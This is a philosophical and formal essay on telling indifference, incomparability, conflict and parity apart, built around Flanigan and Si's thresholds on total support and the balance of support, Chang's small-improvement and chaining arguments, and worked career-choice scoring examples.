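# Indifference, incomparability and strict preference: separating them by thresholds on total support and on the balance of support

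## Three ways a comparison can come out

When people compare two options, they sometimes neither rank one above the other nor rank them as equal. Most models in preference theory, the study of how people rank options, idealise by assuming that people always do one or the other. A person who does neither may have almost no reason to choose either option, or plenty of reason to choose each. These two cases look much the same from the outside, because in both the person has no ready answer.

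Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, study how to learn what people want from automated decision rules. They illustrate the contrast between indifference and conflict with two questions one might ask people about a runaway trolley. In the first, the trolley must hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich. Most people have no reason to prefer either outcome, a state Flanigan and Si call indifference. In the second, the trolley must hit either your mother or 1,000 strangers. The wish to save as many people as possible and the wish to protect one's family are both strong and favor opposite choices, a state they call conflict.

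The difference matters in practice because researchers often learn preferences through forced comparisons, which require a person to name one of two options. An arbitrary answer about the sandwich does little harm, but an arbitrary answer about your mother enters the data as though it were a settled view.

### Two yes-or-no questions

Theorists usually define the possible outcomes of a comparison using a single relation, *weak preference*, which means "at least as good as". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats weak preference as primitive, mostly for convenience, and defines strict preference and indifference in terms of it. For two options x and y, one asks whether the person regards x as at least as good as y, and whether they regard y as at least as good as x.

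| Is x at least as good as y? | Is y at least as good as x? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Strict preference for x |
| No | Yes | Strict preference for y |
| Yes | Yes | Indifference |
| No | No | Incomparability |

On this scheme, indifference is a definite judgment that two options rank equally, as most people would judge the bag and the sandwich. Incomparability means that neither option ranks at least as high as the other. For example, someone torn between her mother and the strangers may not accept that either outcome is at least as good as the other.

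Indifference and incomparability are both symmetric: if either holds between x and y, it also holds between y and x. This is one reason people confuse them. In *Decision Modelling II*, Tsoukiàs gives them as two readings of the symmetric part of a preference relation. Only the answers to two questions distinguish them, whether x is at least as good as y and whether y is at least as good as x. Both answers are yes for indifference and no for incomparability.

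It also matters that we start with "at least as good as" rather than "better than". If a theorist starts with "better than" and defines "equally good" as "neither is better", the bag and the sandwich come out equally good, but so do your mother and the 1,000 strangers. Sören Halldén, whose 1957 book is the usual starting point for the logic of preference, distinguished this negative sense of "equally good" from a positive one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) explains. In the positive sense, two options are equally good only if whatever is better than one is better than the other, and whatever is worse than one is worse than the other. The negative sense makes "better, worse or equally good" true of every pair by definition, so a theorist who adopts it rules out incomparability before looking at any evidence. A questionnaire with a single box for "no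 preference" also fails to separate incomparability from indifference.

### Completeness, transitivity and the single number

A person's preferences are *complete* if, for every pair of options, the answer to at least one of the two questions is yes. They are *transitive* if, whenever x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, x is also at least as good as z. Preferences with both properties rank all the options in a single order, with ties allowed. Economists tend to treat the two properties differently. *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* (2023), for example, describes transitivity as capturing rationality and completeness as more a matter of decisiveness.

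Indifference is not always transitive. Suppose there are 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later cup with one grain more than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a person might well be indifferent between each cup and the next. She may still strictly prefer the first cup to the last. Anyone building a model that treats small differences as no difference has to account for this.

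Standard utility theory assigns each option a number, its utility, and counts x as at least as good as y exactly when x's utility is at least as large as y's. Of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, so the answer to at least one of the two questions is always yes, and the bottom row of the table is empty whatever the utilities are. "At least as good as" is also transitive, because "at least as large as" is transitive.

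An analyst who gives each outcome a single number has two ways to represent the choice between your mother and the strangers. She can make the numbers equal, which treats the case as indifference, like the bag and the sandwich, or unequal, which implies that you have a strict preference you can't find. Adding random error, as statistical models of choice do, doesn't help much. A person whose options score nearly the same then picks each about half the time. As Flanigan and Si observe, such models reduce indecision to noise between decisive answers, and the noise looks the same whether the scores are close because nothing matters or because a great deal does.

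Doubts about completeness are nearly as old as the modern theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility from axioms that include completeness, but they thought the assumption "very dubious" as an idealisation, as Cailloux and Destercke report in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2017). Aumann developed a parallel theory in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962). When preferences are incomplete, an analyst can still require that x get a higher number than y whenever the person strictly prefers x to y, but she can no longer infer a preference from a higher number.

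Cailloux and Destercke go further and argue that completeness is false as a description of people. On their definition, someone prefers x to y only if the attraction to x is stable over a reasonable time and survives irrelevant changes in how the question is presented. They cite an experiment by Tversky, Sattath and Slovic on two programmes for a polluted beach, a full clean-up at $750,000 a year and a partial one at $250,000. Of 104 people who chose directly, 48% took the full clean-up. Another 170 people supplied a missing figure that would make the programmes equally attractive, and only 12% of their figures implied a preference for the full clean-up. If the ranking depends this much on how the question is asked, many of these people probably had no stable ranking, though the experiment does not show whether they were indifferent or torn.

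In *Consequences of comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl argue that all agents, rational or not, have complete preferences. They derive this from a principle about the logic of comparative expressions. If they are right, you do rank your mother against the strangers, and your difficulty must lie elsewhere, perhaps in discovering what the ranking is. One could still model being torn, but not as a gap in the ranking.

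### How much is at stake, and how one-sided it is

Two yes-or-no answers separate the trolley cases but don't explain why the cases differ. To explain this, Flanigan and Si suppose that a person judges by several considerations, which they call "priorities", each with its own ranking of the options and its own importance to the person. The considerations that favour one option go into one tally and those that favour the other go into a second, and at this stage the two tallies are not offset against each other.

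Adding the two tallies gives the total, which measures how much is at stake between the options. Subtracting one from the other gives the balance, which measures how far one tally exceeds the other. Both tallies are almost empty for the bag and the sandwich, and full for your mother and the strangers. The balance could be roughly zero in each case, so a single net score can fail to distinguish them, but their totals are far apart. A clear winner requires a substantial total with most of it on one side. For example, if your mother were among the 1,000 and a lone stranger were on the other track, the number of lives and the tie of family would both favor saving the 1,000.

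On Flanigan and Si's account, the balance of support matters only once total support is high enough. If you slightly dislike litter and would slightly rather see the sandwich flattened than the bag shredded, all your reasons favour the same option. Flanigan and Si would still count you as indifferent, because those reasons are tiny.

"At stake" here refers to the difference between the options, not to how grave the outcome is. A trolley that must hit one of two groups of three strangers will kill three people either way. The aim of saving as many people as possible gives no reason to pick either group, so Flanigan and Si treat that consideration as inactive. If nothing else distinguishes the groups, the person choosing counts as indifferent, however terrible the situation.

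This explanation doesn't reproduce the yes-or-no definitions exactly. Suppose a person thinks through weighty considerations on both sides, finds that they balance perfectly, and declares the options level. She answers yes twice, so by the table she is indifferent. By the two quantities she is in conflict, since a great deal is at stake and it divides evenly. The category changes because Flanigan and Si have in effect replaced "ranked level" with "too little at stake to separate them". It therefore seems better to call their version *conflict* and keep *incomparability* for answering no twice.

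People also disagree about whether the tallies make sense at all. Tallying requires putting reasons of different kinds on a common scale, and some people think the hardest cases are hard because no such scale exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who cannot say whether she would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda. Someone who believes that those losses cannot be measured on a common scale will object to adding them up, wherever the thresholds are set.

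### Value, preference and knowledge

"Incomparable" and "indifferent" can describe the options themselves, a person's attitude to them, or an observer's information about that attitude. Authors switch between these uses, which causes a fair amount of apparent disagreement.

Two items are incomparable in value, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, when no positive value relation holds between them, meaning no relation, such as "better than", that specifies how they compare. Many philosophers add that the comparison must be in some respect. One career may be incomparable with another in the sense of purpose it brings but plainly better in financial stability. Such claims are about the careers themselves, regardless of what anyone wants. Ruth Chang's proposal that some options are "on a par", neither better nor worse nor equal, is also about value.

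A preference, by contrast, belongs to a particular person. You could believe that saving 1,000 people is better than saving one and still be torn when the one is your mother, or you could firmly prefer that your mother survive while doubting that any fact about value supports that preference. *Value Relations* (Rabinowicz 2008) connects value and preference by taking up Joshua Gert's suggestion that a value comparison is a normative assessment of preference, so that calling x better than y amounts to a judgement about what people ought to prefer. Even on this view, the judgement doesn't describe what any particular person does prefer.

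Incomparability can also reflect what an observer doesn't know. *Preference Reasoning in Matching Procedures* (2017), a study of the French platform for university admissions, treats indifference as information and incomparability as lack of information. An applicant is indifferent between two courses if she declares them equally attractive. If she declares nothing about them, they are incomparable, even if she has a clear favourite. Cailloux and Destercke distinguish this reading of incomparability, "absence of knowledge", from one in which it is a real feature of the preferences, "knowledge of absence". They show that the choice between the two affects what an analyst may infer. Suppose the analyst learns that, among options a, b and c, nothing ranks above a. If she assumes that a complete strict ranking exists, she can conclude that a beats both b and c. If some options may really be incomparable,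 she can conclude only that neither b nor c beats a.

People can also be ignorant themselves. In *Symmetry of Models versus Models of Symmetry*, de Cooman and Miranda (2008) describe two gambles on one toss of a coin. The first wins a euro on heads and loses one on tails, and the second does the reverse. A person who knows that the coin is fair is indifferent between them. A person who knows nothing about the coin, not even whether it has two heads, has no reason to prefer either gamble and is merely undecided. A standard Bayesian model that treats heads and tails alike must give each a probability of one half in both situations, so it represents the undecided person as indifferent. The single utility hid the same distinction in the trolley example.

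In the case of your mother and the strangers, though, you know who is on each track, and the difficulty is that the reasons conflict. Öztürk, Tsoukiàs and Vincke (2003), in *Preference Modelling*, illustrate the difference between ignorance and conflict by asking whether Anaxagoras is intelligent. Someone who has never heard the name will say "I do not know". So may someone who has learned both that Anaxagoras is a Greek philosopher and that Anaxagoras is a dog. Ordinary logic, applied to one starting relation, allows at most three distinct preference relations, so it has only one category for incomparability. Öztürk and colleagues describe how a logic with four truth values, including one for "no information" and one for "contradictory information", can represent ignorance and conflict separately.

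The two trolley states are states of a person's preference. Flanigan and Si call them latent because a researcher sees only the person's answer, which random error or a restricted list of replies may distort. A person forced to choose between the bag and the sandwich, and then between her mother and 1,000 strangers, will name an option each time. From those two answers alone, the researcher could not tell that she was indifferent in the first case and agonised over the second.

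## Why philosophers separate incomparability from equality

A follow-up question can recover some of the information lost in a forced answer. Suppose someone ranks neither of two options above the other, and we then improve one of them slightly. If the options were exactly equal before the change, she should now prefer the improved one. If she still ranks neither above the other, they do not seem to have been equal. Philosophers call this the *small-improvement argument*, and they often call the slight improvement a *sweetening*.

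Ronald de Sousa introduced the argument in 1974, in terms of preference and indifference. Joseph Raz applied it to value in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) and concluded that some options are incomparable. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Chang calls it the strongest existing argument for incomparability, but she accepts only part of Raz's conclusion. Most of the later debate is about what else might be true of a pair that passes the test.

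### Two careers and a thousand dollars

Chang asks her readers to compare a career as a corporate lawyer with one as a philosopher, and to fill in the details until it is as plausible as possible that neither is the better career. Then she raises the lawyer's salary by $1,000. The argument has three premises:

1. Neither the legal career nor the philosophical career is better than the other.
2. The legal career with the raise is better than the legal career without it.
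3. The legal career with the raise is not better than the philosophical career.

The two original careers are therefore not equally good. Neither is better than the other, so none of the three usual relations ("better", "worse" and "equally good") holds between them.

Premise 2 is hard to dispute, because the job is the same and the pay is higher. Premises 1 and 3 are plausible only because the careers differ in so many ways. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) point out in *The case for comparability* that a small raise leaves the overall pattern of advantages almost unchanged. So if it seemed wrong to call either career better before the raise, it seems about as wrong afterward, for the same reasons.

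"Better" has to mean "better as a career" throughout the argument. Chang allows that this standard may be just a list of what matters in a career, such as salary, interesting work and time for family. Stephen Schiffer and Richard Warner objected that the raise might improve the legal career only as a *legal* career, in which case the standard would shift between premises. Chang answers by comparing two legal careers, one in corporate law and one in public interest law, and giving the raise to the public interest lawyer. It still doesn't follow that public interest law is the better legal career.

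### The principle of substitution

The conclusion follows from the premises only if we add a principle of substitution, that anything better than one of two equally good things is also better than the other. Halldén's positive sense of "equally good" includes this principle. If the two careers were equally good in this sense, the legal career with the raise, which is better than the one without, would also be better than the philosophical career. Premise 3 denies this.

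Dorr and colleagues give a short proof that the principle follows from the transitivity of "at least as good as". If the original careers are equally good, each is at least as good as the other. The legal career with an extra $1,000 is at least as good as the original legal career, and so at least as good as the philosophical career. Since it is not better than the philosophical career, the philosophical career must be at least as good as it. The original legal career is at least as good as the philosophical one, so it must also be at least as good as the legal career with the extra $1,000, which is false.

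*The argument from small improvement is a red herring* points out that someone who would rather give up transitivity than completeness can reverse the argument. If one of the three relations always holds, the two original careers are equally good, since neither is better. The legal career with the raise is better than the original legal career but not better than the other career, so transitivity fails. The same judgments about careers support either conclusion, so one needs an independent reason to choose between transitivity and completeness.

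It seems reasonable to keep substitution here, despite the 1,000 cups of coffee, where indifference between neighbouring cups did not lead to indifference between the first and the last. Nobody can taste one grain of sugar, but anyone offered the legal career with or without $1,000 notices the money and takes it, so imperceptible steps don't explain why the raise fails to settle the comparison with philosophy. The coffee does show that a lack of preference that survives a sweetening is not by itself a sign of being torn. A person might not care about the plastic bag and the sandwich even after someone slightly improves the sandwich, which is one reason the threshold rule also uses total support.

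Gustafsson and Espinoza raised a different objection, to the version of the argument which concludes that rational preferences need not be complete. They claim that its two main premises conflict, so nobody should accept both. *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued* (2011) replies that modifying one of the premises avoids the conflict. If that is right, the argument must be stated more carefully, but the objection does not refute its main idea.

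### Ignorance of a ranking that exists

Perhaps one career is better, or the two are equal, and we don't know which. Suppose the philosophical career is slightly better, by a margin that $400 a year would make up. Then premise 1 is false, and so is premise 3, because the raise more than closes the gap. If the margin were worth $5,000, premise 3 would be true and premise 1 would still be false. In both cases, the person choosing might feel that they have no answer. Donald Regan raised this objection against Raz. Things that differ so much are hard to compare, so perhaps all we can rationally say is that we are uncertain.

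Chang replies with a comparison that leaves little room for ignorance, because it concerns only how two drinks taste to you. You taste a sharp, pungent coffee and a soothing jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first cup, but not better than the coffee. Jeff McMahan suggested that your memory of the coffee might fade while you drink the tea, so Chang changes the example to two dresses that you can see at the same time.

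A sceptic could accept this about drinks but still deny it about careers, where nobody has that kind of authority. For these cases Chang describes an appointments committee that has studied two candidates' writings, taken advice from around the world and argued at length. The members conclude that neither candidate has shown more philosophical talent. According to Chang, they take themselves to have evidence that neither is better, not just to lack evidence of a difference, and anyone who says they are wrong must explain why careful people so often make this mistake. That is a fair demand, but how a judgment feels to the people who make it is rather weak evidence that it is correct.

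Chang also has an argument that doesn't rely on any particular pair. She varies the lawyer's salary a dollar at a time. At some high salary the legal career is better than the philosophical one, and at some low salary it is worse. Chang finds it plausible that, between such different careers, a single dollar cannot take the legal career from worse to better. If so, there is some salary at which it is neither better nor worse. The careers are not equally good at that salary either. If they were, fifty cents less would make the legal career worse and fifty cents more would make it better, so a difference of one dollar would take it from worse to better after all.

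Someone who believes in a hidden ranking can answer that one particular dollar makes the difference, though we can't tell which. Some philosophers take the same view of the number of hairs that separates a bald man from one who is not bald. The view is coherent, but it implies an exact exchange rate between salary and everything else that matters in a career.

### Incomparability and its price

Raz trusts the judgments and concludes that no comparison holds between the careers. People who have never heard of the small-improvement argument often reach similar conclusions by thinking about trade-offs. Dorr and colleagues collect examples, though they reject the conclusion. Derek Parfit held that there are no precise truths about which of two painful ordeals is worse when they differ greatly in length and intensity. John Maynard Keynes imagined three sets of experiments, each meant to establish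 a generalisation. One set has more experiments, another varies the irrelevant conditions more carefully, and the last supports a generalisation of wider scope. Keynes thought that none of the three generalisations was the most probable, and that they were not equally probable. Any ranking would need a particular way of weighing the dimensions, and nothing seems to favour one way over the rest.

Chang worries about how incomparability affects choice. In her doctoral thesis, *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (1997), she argues that nobody can justify choosing one alternative over another unless the two are comparable. If she is right and incomparability is common, nobody can justify many of life's largest decisions. Raz is less troubled. He holds that reasons often make several options eligible without ranking them, and that a person may then simply choose. This fits how people talk about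 careers, though Raz still has to explain how such a choice differs from tossing a coin.

### Parity and the chaining argument

Chang agrees that none of the three usual relations (better, worse and equal) holds between the two careers. But Raz's conclusion that they are incomparable also depends on what Chang calls the Trichotomy Thesis, that two comparable things must stand in one of those three relations. She imagines people who recognise only "better" and "worse" and call every other pair incomparable. They would have overlooked equality, and Chang thinks we may have overlooked a fourth relation, *parity*. Like the other three, parity would be a positive relation, so two things "on a par" would be comparable.

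Her main argument for parity, the *chaining argument*, begins with Mozart and Michelangelo. Suppose that neither is more creative than the other and that they are not equally creative. Now imagine a series of sculptors from Michelangelo down to a very bad one, whom Chang calls Talentlessi, each the same as the one before except slightly worse in one respect of creativity. Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, so they are comparable. Chang then appeals to the principle that, between two very different things, a small change in a single respect cannot turn comparability into incomparability. Mozart is therefore comparable with the sculptor one step above Talentlessi, and with the next one, and so on up to Michelangelo. Since none of the usual relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, they must be related in some other way, which Chang calls parity.

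Chang doesn't claim that the principle about small steps holds everywhere. Suppose that we can't trade one person's well-being off against another's, so that one outcome is better than another only if someone is better off and nobody is worse off. In the first outcome you have 10 units of well-being and I have 9, and in the second you have 9 and I have 10. By this rule, the two outcomes are incomparable. If your 9 then rises to 10, the second outcome becomes better than the first, so a small change in one respect has made an incomparable pair comparable.

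Chang therefore restricts the principle to cases where one can balance the relevant respects against each other, leaving room for incomparability where one can't. In their model of the trolley case of your mother and the 1,000 strangers, Flanigan and Si weigh both considerations on a common scale, so by Chang's criterion the case as they model it looks more like parity than incomparability.

The chain can also fail if new considerations enter partway through. Chang imagines a lawyer's salary rising in small steps from $82,000 to $515,600, which was then the average income of the richest 1 percent of American households. At some point the lawyer joins the upper class, and that may matter to the comparison in its own right. If it does, the steps no longer differ in only one respect. Chang thinks the series of sculptors avoids this problem, and her argument needs only one series that does.

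A more serious worry is that the argument resembles the paradox of the heap, or *sorites*. Removing one grain never turns a heap into something that is not a heap, so if we keep removing grains, the last one left must still be a heap. This reasoning fails because "heap" is vague. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that the chaining argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable with" in much the same way. Chang had suggested that "comparable" is not vague, because it doesn't come in degrees, though she was not sure this was decisive. Elson replies that if the word is vague, the argument is most plausibly a sorites, and if it is precise, there is a sharp line between comparable and incomparable pairs, and an opponent has no reason to grant that a small step can never cross it.

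This reply seems strong. Anyone who already accepts incomparability can say that the sculptors become incomparable with Mozart somewhere along the series, but at no exact point. The restriction to cases where one can balance the respects doesn't obviously help, because whether one can balance them is part of the dispute.

### Vagueness about which is better

Philosophy is the better career when the law salary is low, and law is better when it is high. John Broome argues in "Is Incommensurability Vagueness?" (1997) that the whole range in between is vague. At those salaries it is neither true nor false that law is better, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald.

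Broome argues against incomparability by considering its boundaries. Suppose there is a range of salaries at which it is false that either career is better. The upper edge of this range is presumably vague, because nobody can name the salary at which law first becomes better. Near that edge, it is false that philosophy is better and not quite false that law is better. Broome thinks this asymmetry is enough to make law better. According to his *collapsing principle*, x is better than y if it is false that y is better than x and not false that x is better than y. Given this principle, a range of incomparability cannot have a vague edge. Sharp edges are implausible, so Broome rejects the range of incomparability and keeps the vagueness.

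*Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004) called the collapsing principle dubious, and Dorr and colleagues offer a counterexample. A sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is not yet determinate whether the crown is part of the statue. The original bronze is certainly not heavier than the statue, and it is not determinately false that the statue is heavier than the original bronze, so the principle implies that the statue is heavier. Likewise, the statue is certainly not heavier than the original bronze and the crown together, and it is not determinately false that the two together are heavier than the statue, so the principle implies that they are heavier. The statue would then have to contain some but not all of the crown, and it certainly doesn't. Elson, in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, argues that the principle yields a contradiction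 from any borderline case, so that it is either false or has nothing to apply to.

One can still hold that hard cases are vague without relying on Broome's principle. Elson argues in *Incommensurability as Vagueness* that vagueness can explain most of what is puzzling about them. On this view, the $1,000 raise makes little difference to the comparison between the two careers because it is small next to the range of salaries over which "better" is vague. We then mistake "not definitely better" for "definitely not better", so premises 1 and 3 seem true. Espinoza makes a similar objection in *The small improvement argument* (2008), that the argument fails to distinguish incomparability from indeterminacy in the words "better", "worse" and "equally good".

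Chang replies to this too. She imagines Jack, who knows everything relevant and must sort cases into two piles, those where a word applies and those where it doesn't. If Herbert is a borderline case of baldness, Jack may toss a coin to decide where he goes, and if Jill puts him in the other pile, they have no real disagreement. But if they disagree about whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, or whether keeping a certain promise is morally better than bringing about great happiness, each has something to argue for, and a coin toss would be the wrong way to settle the question.

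One could object that the possible weightings of originality against clarity play the same role as the possible definitions of "bald". Chang answers that people can argue about which weighting is right. Her reply works well against the idea that hard choices are only about how to use words, but less well against the view that evaluative words are vague in a way that stipulation can't settle. Chang says only that someone who holds this view would need to give a new account of vagueness.

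### Defining value by permissible preference

Joshua Gert and Wlodek Rabinowicz try to explain parity by asking what people may reasonably prefer. Rabinowicz takes every preference ranking that a reasonable person could have, including those that leave some pairs unranked, and defines relations of value by what all these rankings have in common.

| Relation between x and y | Condition on the permissible rankings |
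|---|---|
| x is better than y | All of them place x above y |
| x and y are equally good | All of them place x and y level |
| x and y are on a par | At least one places x above y, and at least one places y above x |
| x and y are incomparable | All of them leave x and y unranked |

Suppose there are only two permissible rankings of the careers. One places law with the raise first, then law without it, then philosophy. The other places philosophy first and keeps the two legal careers in the same order. Both rankings place law with the raise above law without it, so law with the raise is better. They disagree about whether philosophy ranks above or below the legal careers, so philosophy is on a par with each of them. All three premises of the small-improvement argument are therefore true.

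In this example every permissible ranking is complete, and one reasonable person could firmly prefer law while another firmly prefers philosophy. If the careers were incomparable, reason would require everyone to leave them unranked. So parity between two options doesn't imply that any particular person feels conflicted about them, and a researcher who finds that a group is divided hasn't shown that its individual members are conflicted.

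Rabinowicz counts x as at least as good as y when everyone is rationally required either to prefer x or to be indifferent. Suppose preferring x and being indifferent are both permissible, but preferring y is not. Then x is at least as good as y, and y is not at least as good as x, but x is not better, because nobody has to prefer it. Dorr and colleagues think this is reason enough to reject the analysis, since "better" ordinarily means just "at least as good, and not the reverse". Rabinowicz seems willing to accept the result.

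Gert also doubts that parity is a basic relation alongside the other three. Chang, in *Parity, interval value, and choice*, defends its independence and argues that one cannot represent parity by giving each option a range of values. Suppose x is better than y exactly when x's whole range lies above y's, and each of the two careers gets a small raise that makes it better than it was. Each improved career's range must then lie entirely above its original range. The career whose original range reaches higher will, once improved, lie above both original ranges. So at least one raise must make a career better than its unimproved rival, whereas in a hard case we would expect neither to do so. Rabinowicz's set of whole rankings doesn't have this problem.

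In *Incommensurability and vagueness*, Rabinowicz (2009) adds vagueness to his model to cast doubt on Broome's claim that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability. Roughly, it may be vague which preferences are permissible even though some pairs are definitely on a par.

### The case for comparing everything

Dorr and colleagues base their defence of full comparability on how comparative language works. They propose that for any adjective F that comes in degrees, such as "good" or "beautiful", if each of x and y is at least as F as itself, then one of them is at least as F as the other. The opening condition excludes things to which the adjective doesn't apply, such as the number five when F is "blue".

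One argument against incomparability starts from inferences that almost everyone seems to accept. If Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, then Kyle's is better. If Alex had no more fun than Sam, then Sam had at least as much fun as Alex. If incomparability were possible, the premise of each inference could be true and its conclusion false. The two papers, for example, might be incomparable, and "good" is the sort of word for which philosophers expect this. Nobody reasons this way about relations that can fail to hold in both directions. For example, nobody infers that your computer is part of my carburettor because my carburettor is not part of your computer.

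A believer in incomparability might reply that "as good as" takes for granted that the two things are comparable. Dorr and colleagues test this with conditionals, which usually preserve what a phrase takes for granted. For example, "if Ryan's Ferrari broke down" takes for granted that Ryan has a Ferrari. Now suppose a teacher says that even if Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's, Taylor will only get an A minus. The remark seems fine even when Taylor's paper is better written and less accurate than Kyle's, and no one would object that the teacher has assumed the papers are comparable.

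Some philosophers think apparent cases of incomparability are borderline cases of the kind that any vague word produces. They keep the classical rule that every statement or its negation holds, unlike someone who says it is neither true nor false that law is the better career. On their view, law is better than, worse than or equal to the other career, though it may be vague which.

The argument from language is impressive, but it has an exception that may matter here. Neither *Reasons and Persons* nor *The Lord of the Rings* seems to be at least as edifying and entertaining as the other, because the first is more edifying and the second more entertaining. Dorr and colleagues respond that "as edifying and entertaining as" is not a genuine comparative, because it is really two separate comparisons. But Chang allows that "good as a career" may be no more than a list of considerations, in which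 case it may also be several comparisons. Dorr and colleagues could answer that people use "better career" as a single word and draw the usual inferences from it.

Some arguments against incomparability use a principle that Carlson and Risberg (2025) discuss in *In defense of value incomparability*, called Strong Monotonicity: if x is good and y is not good, then x is better than y. Roughly, suppose a series of things, each incomparable with the next, ran from something excellent to something dreadful. Somewhere in the series, a good thing would be next to one that is not good. By Strong Monotonicity, the good one would be better, so the two would not be incomparable. Carlson and Risberg answer these arguments and maintain that incomparability is possible. A defender of incomparability who simply denied the principle would have to say that a good career might not be better than one that isn't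 good, which sounds odd.

Even if Dorr and colleagues are right, their conclusion is compatible with models that have gaps. They note that logicians sometimes use "at least as strong as" to mean "entails", and that two statements may each fail to entail the other. They don't count this as a counterexample, because the logicians have given the phrase a technical meaning. An economist could likewise define a technical relation that holds only when the support for one option clearly exceeds the support for the other. Such a relation would leave gaps whatever the logic of "better" is, but those gaps wouldn't prove that neither option is at least as good as the other in the ordinary sense.

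### Tentative and assertive incompleteness

Amartya Sen's *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) distinguishes *tentative* from *assertive* incompleteness in a person's ranking of options. Incompleteness is tentative when she has not yet ranked a pair but might do so with more information or thought. It is assertive when she maintains that the pair cannot be ranked.

Someone who has never met a working philosopher might decline for now to compare a career in philosophy with one in law. After a year in each job, she might still decline and add that nothing further would help. Her two answers would look the same on a questionnaire, but waiting may help in the first, tentative case and is pointless in the second, assertive one. Sen also stressed that incompleteness need not prevent choice. One can choose an option that nothing else beats, even if it doesn't beat everything else.

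Cailloux and Destercke's contrast between "absence of knowledge" and "knowledge of absence" resembles Sen's distinction between tentative and assertive incompleteness. But their contrast concerns what an analyst knows about somebody's preferences, whereas Sen's distinction also applies to a person considering her own. Someone who believes in a hidden ranking will treat all incompleteness as tentative, at least in principle. Raz's view is the clearest example of assertive incompleteness. Vagueness fits neither description well, since more information wouldn't settle the matter, but one might hesitate to say that no ranking exists.

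### What each reading asks of a formal model

If a hidden ranking exists, standard utility theory can stay as it is. Each career still has a single utility value, and the analyst adds an error term for the person's failure to see it. A $1,000 raise for the law career then makes people slightly more likely to choose it.

Raz's reading requires that "at least as good as" can fail in both directions while remaining transitive. A single number for each career rules this out, as Rabinowicz notes in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*. An analyst could instead keep one number for each consideration and rank a pair only when all the considerations agree. That would correctly leave some pairs unranked, but also many that should be ranked, since a single trivial consideration on the other side would block a ranking.

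Parity needs a fourth relation that is symmetric, like equality, but not transitive. The legal career is on a par with the philosophical one both before and after the raise, yet the raise makes the legal career better. Relabeling a model's gaps as parity adds nothing unless the label makes some difference, such as to which choices count as justified in the model.

The natural model of vagueness is a set of complete rankings, one for each acceptable way of weighing the considerations. One option is definitely better than another when it ranks higher in all of them. Rabinowicz's permissible preferences have almost the same structure, so the same mathematics can represent either vagueness or parity, depending on what the rankings stand for. We probably couldn't tell from one person's choices which interpretation is correct.

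Vagueness is also a problem for any model with fixed thresholds, including Flanigan and Si's. With a fixed threshold, a single extra dollar of salary could turn conflict into strict preference. Anyone who thinks the boundary is blurred will want to let the threshold take several values, or to treat its exact position as a modeling convenience.

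## Scoring the support for each option separately

Thresholds apply to numbers, so the next step is to turn the two tallies into scores. Each consideration must rank every option, but it can rank some as tied. Flanigan and Si represent each ranking with a utility scale on which no two options differ by more than 1. They represent the importance of consideration j to the person with a weight, ω_j, and the weights sum to 1.

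Now take two options, x and y. For each consideration, let Δ_j be the utility of x minus the utility of y, so that a positive gap favours x and a negative gap favours y. Multiply each gap by its weight, then add up the positive results and the negative results separately:

- Support for x: s+ = the sum of ω_j × Δ_j over the considerations that favour x
- Support against x: s− = the sum of ω_j × |Δ_j| over the considerations that favour y
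- Total support: r = s+ plus s−
- Balance of support: κ = s+ minus s−

Flanigan and Si call r the "valence" of the comparison and κ its "decisiveness".

Suppose a student is choosing between law (x) and philosophy (y), and cares about three things.

| Consideration | Weight | Gap | Adds to s+ | Adds to s− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.4 | +0.8 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Interest of the work | 0.4 | −0.7 | 0 | 0.28 |
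| Time for family | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.32 | 0.30 |

Total support is 0.62 and the balance is 0.02 in favour of law. Suppose she then compares two law firms that differ only in pay, with a gap of +0.05. Then s+ is 0.02, s− is zero, and both r and κ are 0.02. The balance is the same in both comparisons, although she has a lot at stake in the choice of career and almost nothing in the choice of firm.

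If an analyst gives each option a single overall utility, the weighted sum of its utilities on the three considerations, the two options differ by 0.02 in both cases. The difference between two such sums is always κ, whatever the value of r. With the noise level in Flanigan and Si's simulations, the standard statistical model of choice predicts that the student will pick law over philosophy about 55% of the time, and the better-paid firm just as often.

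More forced choices wouldn't help. Flanigan and Si's proof that their model includes the standard one as a special case shows that one can always replace a list of considerations with a single consideration that has the same κ for every pair. Someone with a single consideration is never torn, because all her support in any pair is for the same option. If people answer as the standard model describes, we can't infer from their forced choices how many considerations they have.

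Total support, r, also depends on how we set the scales. Suppose we extend the pay scale to cover a wider range of salaries, so that the gap between law and philosophy falls from 0.8 to 0.4. To describe the same student, we must double the weight on pay relative to the other weights, then rescale all the weights to sum to 1. Total support falls from 0.62 to about 0.44, although nothing about her has changed. The relative balance, κ divided by r, stays at about 0.03. A threshold on total support therefore means little until we have fixed the scales.

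Some people also refuse to trade certain values for anything else. Flanigan and Si concede that they treat all considerations as the same kind of thing, so a sacred value is just one with a very large weight. They can approximate a strict order of priority by making the weights fall steeply, but only if the gaps between the options on the more important considerations are never tiny.

### Positive and negative attitudes

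Psychologists who measure attitudes ran into the same problem earlier. A questionnaire usually offers one scale from very negative to very positive, and a mark in the middle may come from someone with no feelings about the topic or from someone with strong feelings both ways. Priester and Petty (1996) give the example of Hamlet, who longs for death and fears it. If he answered "neutral" to a question about suicide, the researcher would miss most of what he thinks. Cacioppo, Gardner and Berntson write in *Beyond Bipolar Conceptualizations and Measures* that such a scale gauges only the net predisposition, which corresponds to κ.

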